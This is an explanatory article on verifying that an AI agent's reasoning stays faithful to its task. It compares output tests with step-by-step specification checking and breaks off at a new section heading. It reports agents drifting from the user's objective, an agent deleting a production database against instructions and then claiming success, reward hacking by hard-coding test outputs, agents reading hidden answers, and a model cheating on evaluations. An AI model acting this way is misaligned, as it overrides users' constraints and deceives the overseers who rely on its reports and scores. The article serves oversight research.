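# Verifying that an autonomous agent's reasoning still serves its original task

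## What it means for reasoning to refine a task objective

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or making a payment, and reading each result before choosing the next action. The objective is what the person who set the task asked for, including any constraints, which are conditions that must hold throughout the task. On a long task, the agent soon stops working from the original wording of the objective. It splits the objective into subgoals (smaller goals it adopts as means), adds assumptions, summarises what it has done and decides when it has finished. Each of these steps restates the task, and the restatement can be wrong. Verifying the agent's reasoning means checking that its restatements still serve the objective.

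Forrester's August 2026 article *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a simple example. A user asks an agent for the cheapest compliant cloud hosting provider for a new workload. During its research, the agent finds that some migrations are much harder than others and begins to give more weight to speed of implementation. It then recommends a provider that costs 40% more but deploys faster. The agent was authorised to take every action and use every source, and its recommendation is reasonable but doesn't answer the user's question.

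Some invented prices make it possible to find the step that fails. Suppose Provider A charges $1,000 a month, Provider B charges $1,400 and Provider C charges $800, and that C stores data in a country that the company's policy rules out. The agent's reasoning might run as follows:

1. It reads the policy and drops C.
2. It collects the prices of A and B.
3. It reads the migration guides and notes that moving to A takes six weeks and moving to B takes one.
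4. It decides to rank the providers on price and speed together, counting each week of migration as equal to $100 a month.
5. It works out a score of 1,600 for A and 1,500 for B.
6. It recommends B and reports that the task is complete.

The reasoning fails at step 4. The earlier steps narrow the search or add a true fact, and the later steps follow correctly from the new ranking. With any weight below $80 a week, the agent would still have recommended A. At $50, for instance, A scores 1,300 and B scores 1,450. The user would then have received the right answer and could not have told from the recommendation that the agent was already pursuing a different goal.

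### The loop in which an agent restates its task

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent cannot observe the whole world, so it maintains a belief state, its running picture of the situation. In each round, it plans from its belief state and the goal, turns the plan into an action (usually a call to an external tool), observes what happened, stores the action and observation in memory, and updates its belief state. The text the model writes while working out what to do is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The full record of the run, with reasoning, tool calls, tool results and messages in order, is its trajectory.

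The survey also breaks the planning step down further. Writing g for the user's goal, b₀ for the belief state at the start and bₜ for the belief state in round t, the agent computes:

- I = Understand(b₀, g), its reading of what the user wants
- Iₜ = Decompose(bₜ, I), the subgoal for this round
- pₜ = Plan(bₜ, Iₜ), the plan for this round

The goal g appears only in the first line. After that, the agent works from its own reading of the goal, so a misreading carries into every later subgoal. Lin and colleagues write more generally that an agent's mistakes can arise mid-run, then propagate and accumulate, whereas earlier research on language models dealt mostly with single-step errors.

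Context compaction can also restate the task during a long run. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the software around the model may replace the earlier part with a summary. If the summary of the hosting run reads "comparing A and B on price and migration time", the agent continues from a version of the task in which migration time is already a criterion.

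An agent's claim to have finished also depends on how it has restated the task, because it measures its work against its current idea of what finishing means. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) recounts a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's entire production database, though the user had told it not to make destructive changes without permission. The agent then reported that it had completed the task successfully.

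### Refinement in programming

Batole and colleagues call the distance between an instruction in ordinary language and an agent's behaviour a refinement gap. They borrow the term from program design. In 1971 Niklaus Wirth described stepwise refinement, a method Edsger Dijkstra also proposed. The programmer starts with a statement of what a program must do and replaces it, part by part, with more concrete statements until a computer can run the whole. Ralph-Johan Back gave the method a logical foundation in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and the theory that grew out of it is called the refinement calculus.

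*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) defines a program Q as refining a program P when Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Anyone who would accept P can therefore accept Q.

The definition covers specifications as well as finished programs. A specification has a precondition p, which picks out the starting states that it covers, and a relation Q, which lists the results it allows from each of them. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, prove that a new specification (p′, Q′) refines an old one (p, Q) exactly when two conditions hold for every starting state s and every result t:

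p(s) ⇒ p′(s)

p(s) ∧ Q′(s, t) ⇒ Q(s, t)

In words, the new specification accepts every starting state that the old one accepted, and from those states it yields only results that the old one allowed. An example from the same book fits in three lines:

- Old: if x is greater than 0, replace x with any smaller number.
- New: if x is greater than 0, replace x with x − 1.
- Check: the starting states are the same, and x − 1 is always smaller than x, so the new specification refines the old.

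Small changes to the rule can break either condition. "If x is greater than 10, replace x with x − 1" breaks the first because it doesn't cover a starting value of 5. "If x is greater than 0, replace x with any number no larger than x" breaks the second because it allows x to stay the same.

Likewise, in the hosting case, the objective covers any market with at least one compliant provider and allows only a compliant provider that no other compliant provider undercuts. At the prices above, only A qualifies. Step 4 replaces the objective with a ranking that allows B, so it breaks the second condition. An agent could also break the first condition with a plan that works only if every provider publishes its prices, when one of them gives quotes on request instead. The agent may choose where to look for prices and in what order, because the user left both open.

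Morgan and colleagues also prove that refining a fragment of a program in place refines the whole program. If an agent working on a long task turns "find the current price of A" into a dozen tool calls, a checker can therefore compare those calls with that one subgoal, without rechecking the rest of the plan.

The formula has two gaps that matter for agents. One is that a specification nothing can satisfy passes both conditions, because it never yields a forbidden result. Morgan and colleagues call such a specification a miracle. A miracle refines any specification, but no program can implement it, and a mistaken design step can produce one by accident. Suppose the agent decides to recommend the cheapest compliant provider that charges under $900 a month, but the cheapest compliant provider, A, charges $1,000. Under the formula, this is a valid refinement, but the agent can't complete it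 without quietly dropping part of it.

The other gap is that the formula relates starting states to results and leaves out constraints on what happens in between. An agent that deletes a database and then restores it from a backup may finish in an acceptable state despite having broken a constraint. Batole and colleagues address this by expressing the user's intent as a goal G and a set of constraints C. They define a plan as correct when its final state satisfies G and every intermediate state satisfies every constraint in C.

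### From programs to goals

An agent mostly reasons about goals. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, has an account of how goals refine one another. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, Letier and van Lamsweerde describe goals as statements of intent arranged in AND/OR structures. An AND branch lists subgoals that must all be met, while an OR branch lists alternatives. The structures run from broad strategic concerns down to technical requirements and assumptions about the environment.

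Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas laid the groundwork for this approach in 1993. The conditions for a sound refinement go back to Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. Take a parent goal G, subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, and a set D of domain assumptions, meaning statements about the world that the refinement relies on. Then:

- G₁, …, Gₙ and D together entail G: whenever all of them hold, G holds.
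- G₁, …, Gₙ and D are consistent: they can all hold at once.
- No subgoal is superfluous: without any one of them, the others and D no longer entail G.

For the hosting task, G is that the agent recommends the cheapest compliant provider. A sound set of subgoals is to check every provider on the company's approved list for compliance, get a price from each compliant one, and recommend the one with the lowest price. The domain assumptions are that the list contains every provider the company could use and that the company would pay the quoted price. The subgoals and assumptions together entail G, and removing any of the three subgoals breaks the entailment.

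The consistency condition rules out the $900 provider. A checker that applied the ban on superfluous subgoals could have flagged step 3, before anything had gone wrong, because estimating each provider's migration time contributes nothing to finding the cheapest one. Lin and colleagues list irrelevant subgoals, which pull the agent's reasoning away from the user's intention, among the ways agents decompose goals badly. Still, a superfluous subgoal is weak evidence of trouble, since some superfluous steps, such as looking up a price twice, are often prudent.

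Omission, another fault on their list, is a failure of entailment. They also describe agents that put subgoals in the wrong order. The conditions on goals help less here because they treat the subgoals as an unordered set. The refinement calculus handles order better, since one of its laws lets a programmer split a task into two consecutive parts as long as the first establishes what the second assumes. For an agent, that would mean, for example, confirming that a backup exists before running a command that is safe only with one.

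The domain assumptions deserve the most suspicion. If the quoted prices leave out data-transfer fees, the agent can achieve every subgoal and still recommend the wrong provider. An agent can also justify almost any decomposition by assuming enough. If it assumes that each week of migration costs the company $100 a month, and that "cheapest" includes such costs, then step 4 becomes a valid way of finding the cheapest provider. Logic alone cannot settle whether the step is justified, so someone has to check whether the assumptions are true and what grounds the agent had for them.

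### How small departures add up

Back and von Wright rely on the transitivity of refinement, which makes long derivations possible. If S₁ refines S₀, S₂ refines S₁ and so on up to Sₙ, then Sₙ refines S₀, because each specification allows only results that the one before it allowed. A checker that confirmed every step against the previous one would therefore never need to compare later steps with the objective, provided that every confirmation was exact and that S₀ was the objective and not the agent's misreading of it.

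In practice a checker of ordinary-language reasoning will often settle for "close enough", and closeness is not transitive. In the hosting example the agent changed its criterion all at once. Suppose instead that it does so gradually. It starts by looking for the lowest price, $1,000. Then it decides that a provider up to 5% dearer would be acceptable if the migration were quicker, which puts the limit at $1,050. A little later it restates the task, treats $1,050 as the going rate and allows another 5%. The limit goes on rising:

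$1,000 → $1,050 → $1,103 → $1,158 → $1,216 → $1,276 → $1,340 → $1,407

After seven restatements, Provider B, at $1,400, is acceptable. A checker that compares each restatement with the previous one and allows a 5% change passes all seven. With the same tolerance, a checker that compares each restatement with the original objective rejects the second, which already allows a price 10.25% above the lowest.

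In general, if each of n steps moves at most a distance ε, together they can move as far as nε from the starting point, but no farther. If ε is a percentage change, the changes compound and the limit is (1 + ε)ⁿ − 1. Steps in different directions can partly cancel, so the total may be smaller, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents' departures accumulate. But an agent that has found one attractive consideration, such as speed, has a reason to keep moving in the same direction.

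Long runs are also a problem for exact checking, because transitivity guarantees that the final step refines the original task only if every step is a valid refinement of the one before. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being valid, a 200-step run has only a 13% chance of containing no invalid step.

A checker can compare an agent's reasoning with the objective only if the objective has been kept. Context compaction can remove the user's words from the history that the agent reads, and the most recent summary may then be the only statement of the task the agent has. A checker therefore needs an objective of record, which is the stored text of the objective together with every authorised change to it. It also needs the chain of subgoals to understand how a step relates to that text. "Open the price list of Provider A" has no obvious relation to "find the cheapest compliant provider"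 until the subgoals in between connect the two. The checker can then compare the chain with the objective to see how far it has departed from it.

### Where the analogy strains

The refinement calculus starts from a specification with an exact meaning, which an objective in ordinary language doesn't have. Even "cheapest" is open to interpretation. Suppose each week of migration takes $1,000 of engineers' time. Over the first year, A costs $18,000 ($12,000 in fees and $6,000 in migration) and B costs $17,800 ($16,800 in fees and $1,000 in migration). On that reading, B is the cheapest provider and the agent was right to recommend it. Over two years, A costs $30,000 and B costs $34,600, so the agent was wrong. Whether step 4 was a valid refinement depends on what the user meant, and the user may not have thought about it.

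The idea of refinement still has some use here. An agent that writes "I take 'cheapest' to mean total cost in the first year" has offered an interpretation that the user can accept or reject, whereas one that writes "speed matters too" has added a second aim. Lin and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification when a goal is vague or incomplete, and one question would have been enough in the hosting case.

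Batole and colleagues define a plan as correct with respect to the formal version of an instruction, so a proof of correctness is only as good as the translation into formal language. Forrester gives an example of how much a translation can lose. A company caps each payment at $1,000, and an agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. Each transfer passes the check. Splitting the payment is a valid refinement of the rule as written, but it defeats the rule's purpose.

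Another difficulty is that most of what an agent writes while reasoning doesn't refine anything. It guesses, recalls facts, tries an approach and abandons it. Back and von Wright describe something similar in explorative programming, where the programmer develops the program and its specification together and makes both more precise along the way. Many agent tasks are like this. Nobody can write down in advance what a correct answer to "find out why sign-ups fell in March" will contain, so the agent has to form subgoals, test them and drop most of them. In requirements engineering terms, it is moving between the branches of an OR, which is acceptable.

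A workable definition has to allow for exploratory thinking. Reasoning fidelity is the property that each step of an agent's reasoning is still a valid refinement of the objective. A "step" is best understood here as a commitment: a subgoal the agent adopts, an assumption it relies on, a criterion it applies, a summary it continues from, or a claim that it has finished. An agent that asks "What if I ranked them by speed as well?" makes a commitment only when it ranks them by speed and acts on the result. The distinction is sometimes blurry, since an idea the agent considered in passing can later become a premise, but without some such distinction every stray thought would count as a violation.

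Reasoning fidelity differs from faithfulness, which means that a reasoning trace reports the actual causes of the model's action. If an agent told to prioritize price writes that it now prefers speed, its trace may be faithful even though its reasoning no longer serves the objective. The agent could also write a flawless argument based on price but have chosen for some other reason, which would make the trace unfaithful.

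There are three main approaches to making sure that an agent's reasoning still serves its objective. The first is to check the agent's output with tests, security scans and reviews of diffs (the line-by-line changes to files). The second is to check each step against a specification as the agent works. The third is to have a judge model (a language model that grades all or part of another model's trajectory) read the agent's plan and reasoning.

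## The case for judging an agent by tests, diffs and security scans

Developers usually judge a coding agent by running tests on the code it wrote. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a reason for this by distinguishing the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If it does, and the flight and price are right, there seems to be no reason to care how the agent reasoned.

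### The advantages of checking results

Output checks are cheap and repeatable. A test suite can run after every change an agent makes, and it normally gives the same result on the same code, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun it. A judge model costs more and may grade the same run differently the second time. Having people read whole runs is slower and more expensive still.

Tests also ignore what the agent says about its own work, so a false claim of success doesn't affect their results. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 runs by agents that use websites with the verdicts of judge models and fixed rules. The rules check results, such as the agent's final answer or the contents of the last page. In one run, the user wanted a list filtered by an ID. The agent failed several times and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the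 judge model repeated the claim and passed the run. A rule that checked the list would have found no filter. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, against 69.8% for the most precise judge. The study used models released by early 2025, and today's judges may well do better.

Checking results also leaves the agent free to choose its approach. Anthropic warns developers against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. It recommends that developers "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. This advice fits the idea of refinement well, since requiring one approach adds a constraint that the user never set.

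But a check on results can be too narrow in the same way. The rules in AgentRewardBench passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence failed. On WebArena, one of the sets of tasks in the study, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 25.6% of its tasks according to the rules and 42.3% according to the experts.

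### What a passing test establishes

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with an expected one. A passing suite therefore samples the program's behaviour, and its value depends on how the testers chose the inputs. Suppose a program gives wrong results on 1% of the inputs that users will send. If the testers draw their inputs at random from the same population, 59 tests will all pass with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. They would need 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

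A good tester picks awkward cases instead of drawing them at random, so a pass is stronger evidence than the calculation implies. But if the agent can read the tests, it may write code to fit them, and a pass is then weaker evidence or sometimes no evidence at all.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this loss in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, that it could run while working. The visible tests checked the program's features one at a time. Zhao and colleagues then ran held-out tests, which the agent had never seen, to check the same features in combination. The specification required these combinations to work, so a program that satisfied it would pass both sets. They call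 the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure.

One agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the version that scored highest on the visible tests, which was the table.

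Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, although they say the database agent wasn't gaming the tests on purpose. The difference matters a lot for reasoning fidelity, because the database agent may have been trying to build a working database throughout and failed, while the compiler agent had replaced "write a compiler" with "reproduce these outputs". A low score on held-out tests shows that something is wrong with the program, but not whether the agent needs help or has changed its goal.

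The gap was also larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had a gap.

Security bugs provide a second body of evidence, with real projects in place of exercises. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and asked agents to fix them. They then checked each patch in several ways. The results for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models they compared, were as follows:

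| Check | Question it answers | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash input | Does the input that exposed the bug still crash the program? | 90.2% |
| Existing tests | Do the tests that the project already had still pass? | 94.6% |
| Maintainers' tests | Does the program behave as its developers intended on nearby inputs? | 60.7% |

The model's patches stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those patches failed the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix. The existing tests did little to expose the problem.

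One of the bugs shows how a patch can pass two of these checks and fail the other. PHP, a programming language for websites, has a range() function that lists the values between two endpoints. Calling it with the number 9.9 and an empty array crashed the program. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition that decided how to treat mixed inputs. A more defensive patch adds a check where the crash occurred and throws an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But range() is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral in quotation marks, such as 9.9 and '0', and the defensive patch rejects that call. This breaks the first condition for refinement, because the patched program no longer covers every starting state that the original specification covered.

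Le and colleagues also found that showing the agent the crash test mostly helped it pass that test. Using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, they gave the agent the test's source code for 62 bugs in the Go language. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, while the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

The maintainers' tests are not a perfect standard either. They reflect how one team chose to fix a bug, and an agent working from a bug report may have good reasons to fix it differently, so some of the failed patches may have been acceptable. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard and found a similar drop. It tested 11 agents on 213 bugs in C and C++ programs. The best three passed over 97% of tasks when the only check was the original crash input. Their pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% with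 several crash inputs for each bug, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lies outside the functions in the crash report, so ordinary bugs would probably produce a smaller drop.

They describe one such bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Because of a wrong constant, mruby's compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The part that runs the compiled program later tried to read the missing array and crashed. The agent added a check where the crash happened. Similar calls that took another route still crashed, and when the first argument was an array, the program carried on with the wrong data. This could be worse for the user than the crash, since there was no longer any sign that something had gone wrong.

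### When a test fails correct work

A failing test can mislead as well. Le and colleagues describe a run in which an agent fixed a bug correctly and rewrote a test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test file, so the evaluation software couldn't insert their version and recorded a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where one fault was that the grader rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. After the team repaired the grading and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

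Another of Anthropic's examples concerns METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The instructions for some METR tasks were to reach a stated score, but agents had to exceed that score to pass, so models that followed the instruction failed while those that ignored it did better. Because the test measured a different objective from the written one, anyone who looked only at the pass rates would have misjudged which models could be trusted with an instruction.

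### What diffs and security scans add

Diffs show some problems that tests miss. A reviewer who opened the fake compiler and found a table of stored answers would not need a held-out test. A diff also shows changes that no test covers, such as a deleted file or a new dependency. But somebody has to read it, and agents write more code in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues assume that agents now produce more than any developer can review, and the reference programs for their tasks reach 110,000 lines.

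A diff is also poor evidence of what the agent left undone. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers an experiment in which DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning software, had three coding agents build two applications. All the applications contained code to limit how many requests a user could send, but none of the agents had connected it to the application. A reviewer would see that code in the diff, but would notice the missing connection only by knowing it should be there. Actions outside the files, such as sending an email or deleting a record from a live database, don't appear in the diff at all.

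Security scanners look for known kinds of weakness. The simpler ones match patterns in the code, such as a call to an unsafe function, so a clean result means that the code contains none of the patterns on the scanner's list. DryRun found that many of the agents' mistakes were of a different kind. In every final version of the game they built, the agents had written a login check for ordinary requests but hadn't applied it to WebSocket connections, which stay open between the player's browser and the server. Each piece of code looks harmless by itself, and the flaw is in how the pieces connect.

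DryRun's tool reported 143 security issues across the agents' 30 batches of changes, with at least one in 26 of the batches. The company has an interest in the result because it sells a scanner that it says can follow such connections, but its explanation of why pattern matching misses them is sound. Even a perfect scanner would not show whether an agent was still serving its original task, because the agent could build the wrong feature or optimise the wrong quantity without introducing a vulnerability.

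### Identical outputs and different reasons

Suppose a company has removed fax delivery from its invoicing software, and a test for that feature now fails. One agent reads the product notice, confirms that the feature is gone and deletes the test. Another deletes the test just to make the test run pass. The diffs are identical, the remaining tests pass and a security scan finds no problems in either case.

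No improvement in output checks can tell these two runs apart. Write o(r) for the output of a run r, and V for any check that depends only on the output. Then:

If o(r₁) = o(r₂), then V(o(r₁)) = V(o(r₂)).

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

A supporter of output checks can answer that the difference between the two agents doesn't matter. The test was obsolete, both agents were right to delete it, and the user has the same software either way. If the task ends there, this is a good answer, because the user loses nothing even though the second agent was right by luck.

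On a long task, an agent's reason for one step is evidence about what it will do next. Suppose that an hour later, a test of how the software rounds sales tax fails. The agent that checked the product notice will find no reason to remove this test and will repair the rounding, while the agent that wants a passing run will probably delete the test. Output checks might catch that deletion if a reviewer questions every deletion. They are less likely to catch it if they only run the remaining tests, since the agent has removed the one that would have failed. Someone who knew the agent's reason for the first deletion could have stepped in an hour earlier, which matters most when nobody can undo the next step.

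The actions in a trajectory supply part of the information missing from the outputs. Without reading any reasoning, a checker can see that one agent opened the product notice and the other didn't. But an agent might open the notice for an unrelated purpose, or know from an earlier conversation that the feature was gone. The argument shows that outputs leave something out, but not that the agent's written reasoning is a reliable way to recover it.

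Le and colleagues found a real case of this in an early version of their set-up, where the agent could read a folder that held the answers. The agent opened a configuration file there that gave the location of the maintainers' patch, then made edits that matched the patch exactly. Any check on the output that rejected the agent's patch would also reject the maintainers'. The result is fine for a user who wants the bug fixed, but it is no evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed before.

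In another run, the agent searched the project's history for an earlier, related fix and copied its approach almost line for line. Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy, since a human developer would do the same. Copying is acceptable if the task is to repair the software, but it's cheating if the task is to measure the agent's skill.

For evaluators, the choice can greatly change a result. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half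 the time.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules or exploited a loophole. This put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours according to R&D World, but removed most of the information about several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

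The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, though the model's work is the same in each. The estimates differ in how they treat results that the model obtained in the wrong way. METR's normal rule makes sense only if the model has to succeed by allowed means, and a passing test alone can't establish that it did. Many violations will be visible in the model's actions, so the case supports looking beyond the output without proving that anyone has to read the reasoning.

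### How far better tests can go

One natural response to much of this evidence is to write better tests and hide them from the agent, which often worked in these studies. Held-out tests exposed the fake compiler immediately, and the maintainers' tests distinguished the two PHP patches. Richer visible tests can also improve the work. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9. However, it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

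Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. An agent with web access can look up the published fix for a known bug, and Le and colleagues describe a run in which an agent did so in its first few tool calls. A developer can also expose a hidden test by reporting its failure to the agent and asking it to try again.

A larger difficulty is that these studies rely on correct solutions that already exist. The maintainers' tests in the patch study exist because somebody had already fixed each bug. Shen and colleagues compare the agent's patched program with a correctly patched one, and every SpecBench task comes with a reference program that passes all the tests. These are good ways to study agents, but a company that gives an agent a new bug has no finished fix to compare the agent's work with. It can still test general properties, such as whether the program crashes on random inputs, but tests of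 what the developers intended are the hardest to write in advance. In the hosting example, a test for the cheapest compliant provider would have to contain the answer the user wanted the agent to find.

People also overlook requirements, even in thoroughly documented fields. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, for which the compiler should have reported errors. For instance, it accepted a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite had checked only that valid programs ran correctly. A test for the missing requirement takes a few minutes to write once somebody notices the omission, but until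 then the suite won't catch the error.

For some objectives, nobody knows how to write a test. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that what counts as correct depends on the report's purpose. Developers can check that a report's sources support its claims and that it covers certain key facts, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether it answers the question the user had in mind.

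An agent may violate a constraint on its conduct without leaving any trace in the final result. Suppose a user asks an agent to convert a customer database to a new format without sending personal data outside the company. The agent uploads the data to a conversion website, downloads the result and installs it. The new database is correct, so it would pass any test of its contents.

Part of the answer is to apply the same kind of automatic check to the agent's actions. An example in Anthropic's guide requires a customer service agent to verify the customer's identity and caps the refund at 100. Such checks keep most of the advantages of tests, since they take few resources to run, are repeatable, and aren't affected by the agent's explanations. They work for constraints already written as rules, which makes the method close to checking each step against a specification.

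Long projects add the problem that later work depends on earlier decisions. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages, and made each agent extend its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and a later one adds three more languages. An agent that assumes Python in every part of the program can pass the first stage's tests but then has to rewrite much of its code at the second.

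The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. That figure is harsh, because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones and an early mistake can go on causing failures. Without the repeated tests, the same model passed 28.1%. Orlanski and colleagues also measured the structure of the code. For each function f they calculated

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its length in lines. They define structural erosion as the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and on average the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects.

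This is weaker evidence of a change of goal than it may seem. If the user asked only for a Python search tool, building one that handles only Python is a valid refinement of the request. It becomes a fault if the objective included code that others could extend. Erosion is also measured from the output, so a team that cares about it could add it to its checks and see the decline as it happens. But the team can't test at the first stage how well the program will meet requirements that nobody has announced yet. Explicit instructions about quality lowered erosion and repetition at the start, but both then grew at about the same rate as without them.

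## The case for checking each step against a specification

A user who tells an agent to "clean up my disk" hasn't said which files it may delete. The agent decides, and a program can't check that decision because the request contains no condition to evaluate. Batole and colleagues use this example to argue that nobody can check an agent against a person's intent until that intent is expressed in a form a program can test. Once it is, the check can run before each action, in time to prevent damage, and the agent's arguments can't change the result.

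Fraol Batole, the first author, ran into the problem while moving parts of a system called Boa to a new server. In *Keeping coding agents aligned with the original task*, he describes asking coding agents for narrow changes, such as adjusting one deployment setting. The agents edited nearby files that looked relevant. They also wrote some values directly into the database instead of fixing the configuration that produced them. Each action looked defensible by itself, so Batole wanted a way to compare each one with the original task before it ran.

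### How RefineAct turns a request into checks

Batole and colleagues built RefineAct, which works in three stages. A language model translates the request into a goal and a set of constraints, written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A second model turns the goal into an ordered plan. Each step names a tool, a precondition (what must be true before the step) and a postcondition (what the step makes true). While the agent works, a Prolog program compares each proposed action with the plan.

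Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database's schema (the layout of its tables) but not to delete data without permission. The agent proposes the command DROP TABLE users, which would delete the users table and all its data. The planning model has listed DROP as a dangerous pattern, so the verifier rejects the command and tells the agent to alter the table or ask the user. The agent then adds a column to the existing table, and the verifier approves.

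Preconditions keep the steps in order. For the request "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the plan has two steps. Checking the balance has the postcondition "balance known", which is the precondition for the transfer. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the verifier detects that no earlier step has established the precondition and prompts the agent to check the balance.

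The verifier gives one of four verdicts on each action:

- **Approved:** the precondition holds and the action runs.
- **Approved with constraints:** the action may run once the user has confirmed it.
- **Revision required:** a precondition is missing, or the agent has claimed to be finished too early.
- **Rejected:** the action contains a forbidden pattern.

Batole and colleagues define a correct plan as one that ends in a state satisfying G and keeps to C throughout. The running system checks less than this. It doesn't inspect the bank account or the database, so it can't evaluate the constraints in each state. After approving an action, it adds the step's postcondition to a list of facts without testing whether the action had that effect. It also matches dangerous patterns only as text. A rule against DROP would miss DELETE FROM users, which removes every row of the table, unless the planning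 model had also listed that command. The same rule would stop an agent from adding a harmless column called DROP_OFF_DATE.

### RefineAct's results

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes do no real harm. With RefineAct, the share of tasks in which the agent committed a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%. The average score for completing the task rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3, and average time per task rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

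The agents proposed 1,081 actions. The verifier approved 548 outright and 231 subject to confirmation, sent 292 back for revision, and rejected 10. After 198 (68%) of the revision requests, the agent found an action that the verifier approved. Most of the blocked actions were steps in the wrong order or premature claims to have finished, and few were dangerous commands.

Violations remained in about 56 tasks. The rate was lowest (30%) for agents that handle messages and those that manage files and calendars, and highest for those that handle money (47%) or control household devices and robots (48%). Batole and colleagues suggest that the translation into logic misses some of the authorisation steps in financial tasks, and that the physical state of a house is hard to express in logic. After three failed attempts, the verifier lets the agent take its last proposed action, unless that action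 is a claim to have finished.

The confirmations raise another doubt. RefineAct inserts each one into the run as a statement approving that particular tool call, so in the experiment the user in effect agreed 231 times. A real user might refuse, or might agree based on bad information. Forrester describes an agent that asks a manager to approve a vendor, mentioning the vendor's low price but not its pending lawsuit or failed audit.

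It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from formal checking. The only comparison is with an agent that had no checks. OpenAI's o1 wrote the plans, and the verifier's feedback passed hints from them to the agent. Batole and colleagues say in one place that o1 also ran the agent and in another that the weaker GPT-4o-mini did. A comparison with an agent that received the same plan but no verifier would help separate the effect of the plans from that of the checking. The paper is a 2026 manuscript that still has placeholders for its conference and publication details, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

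### Checking reasoning before it is finished

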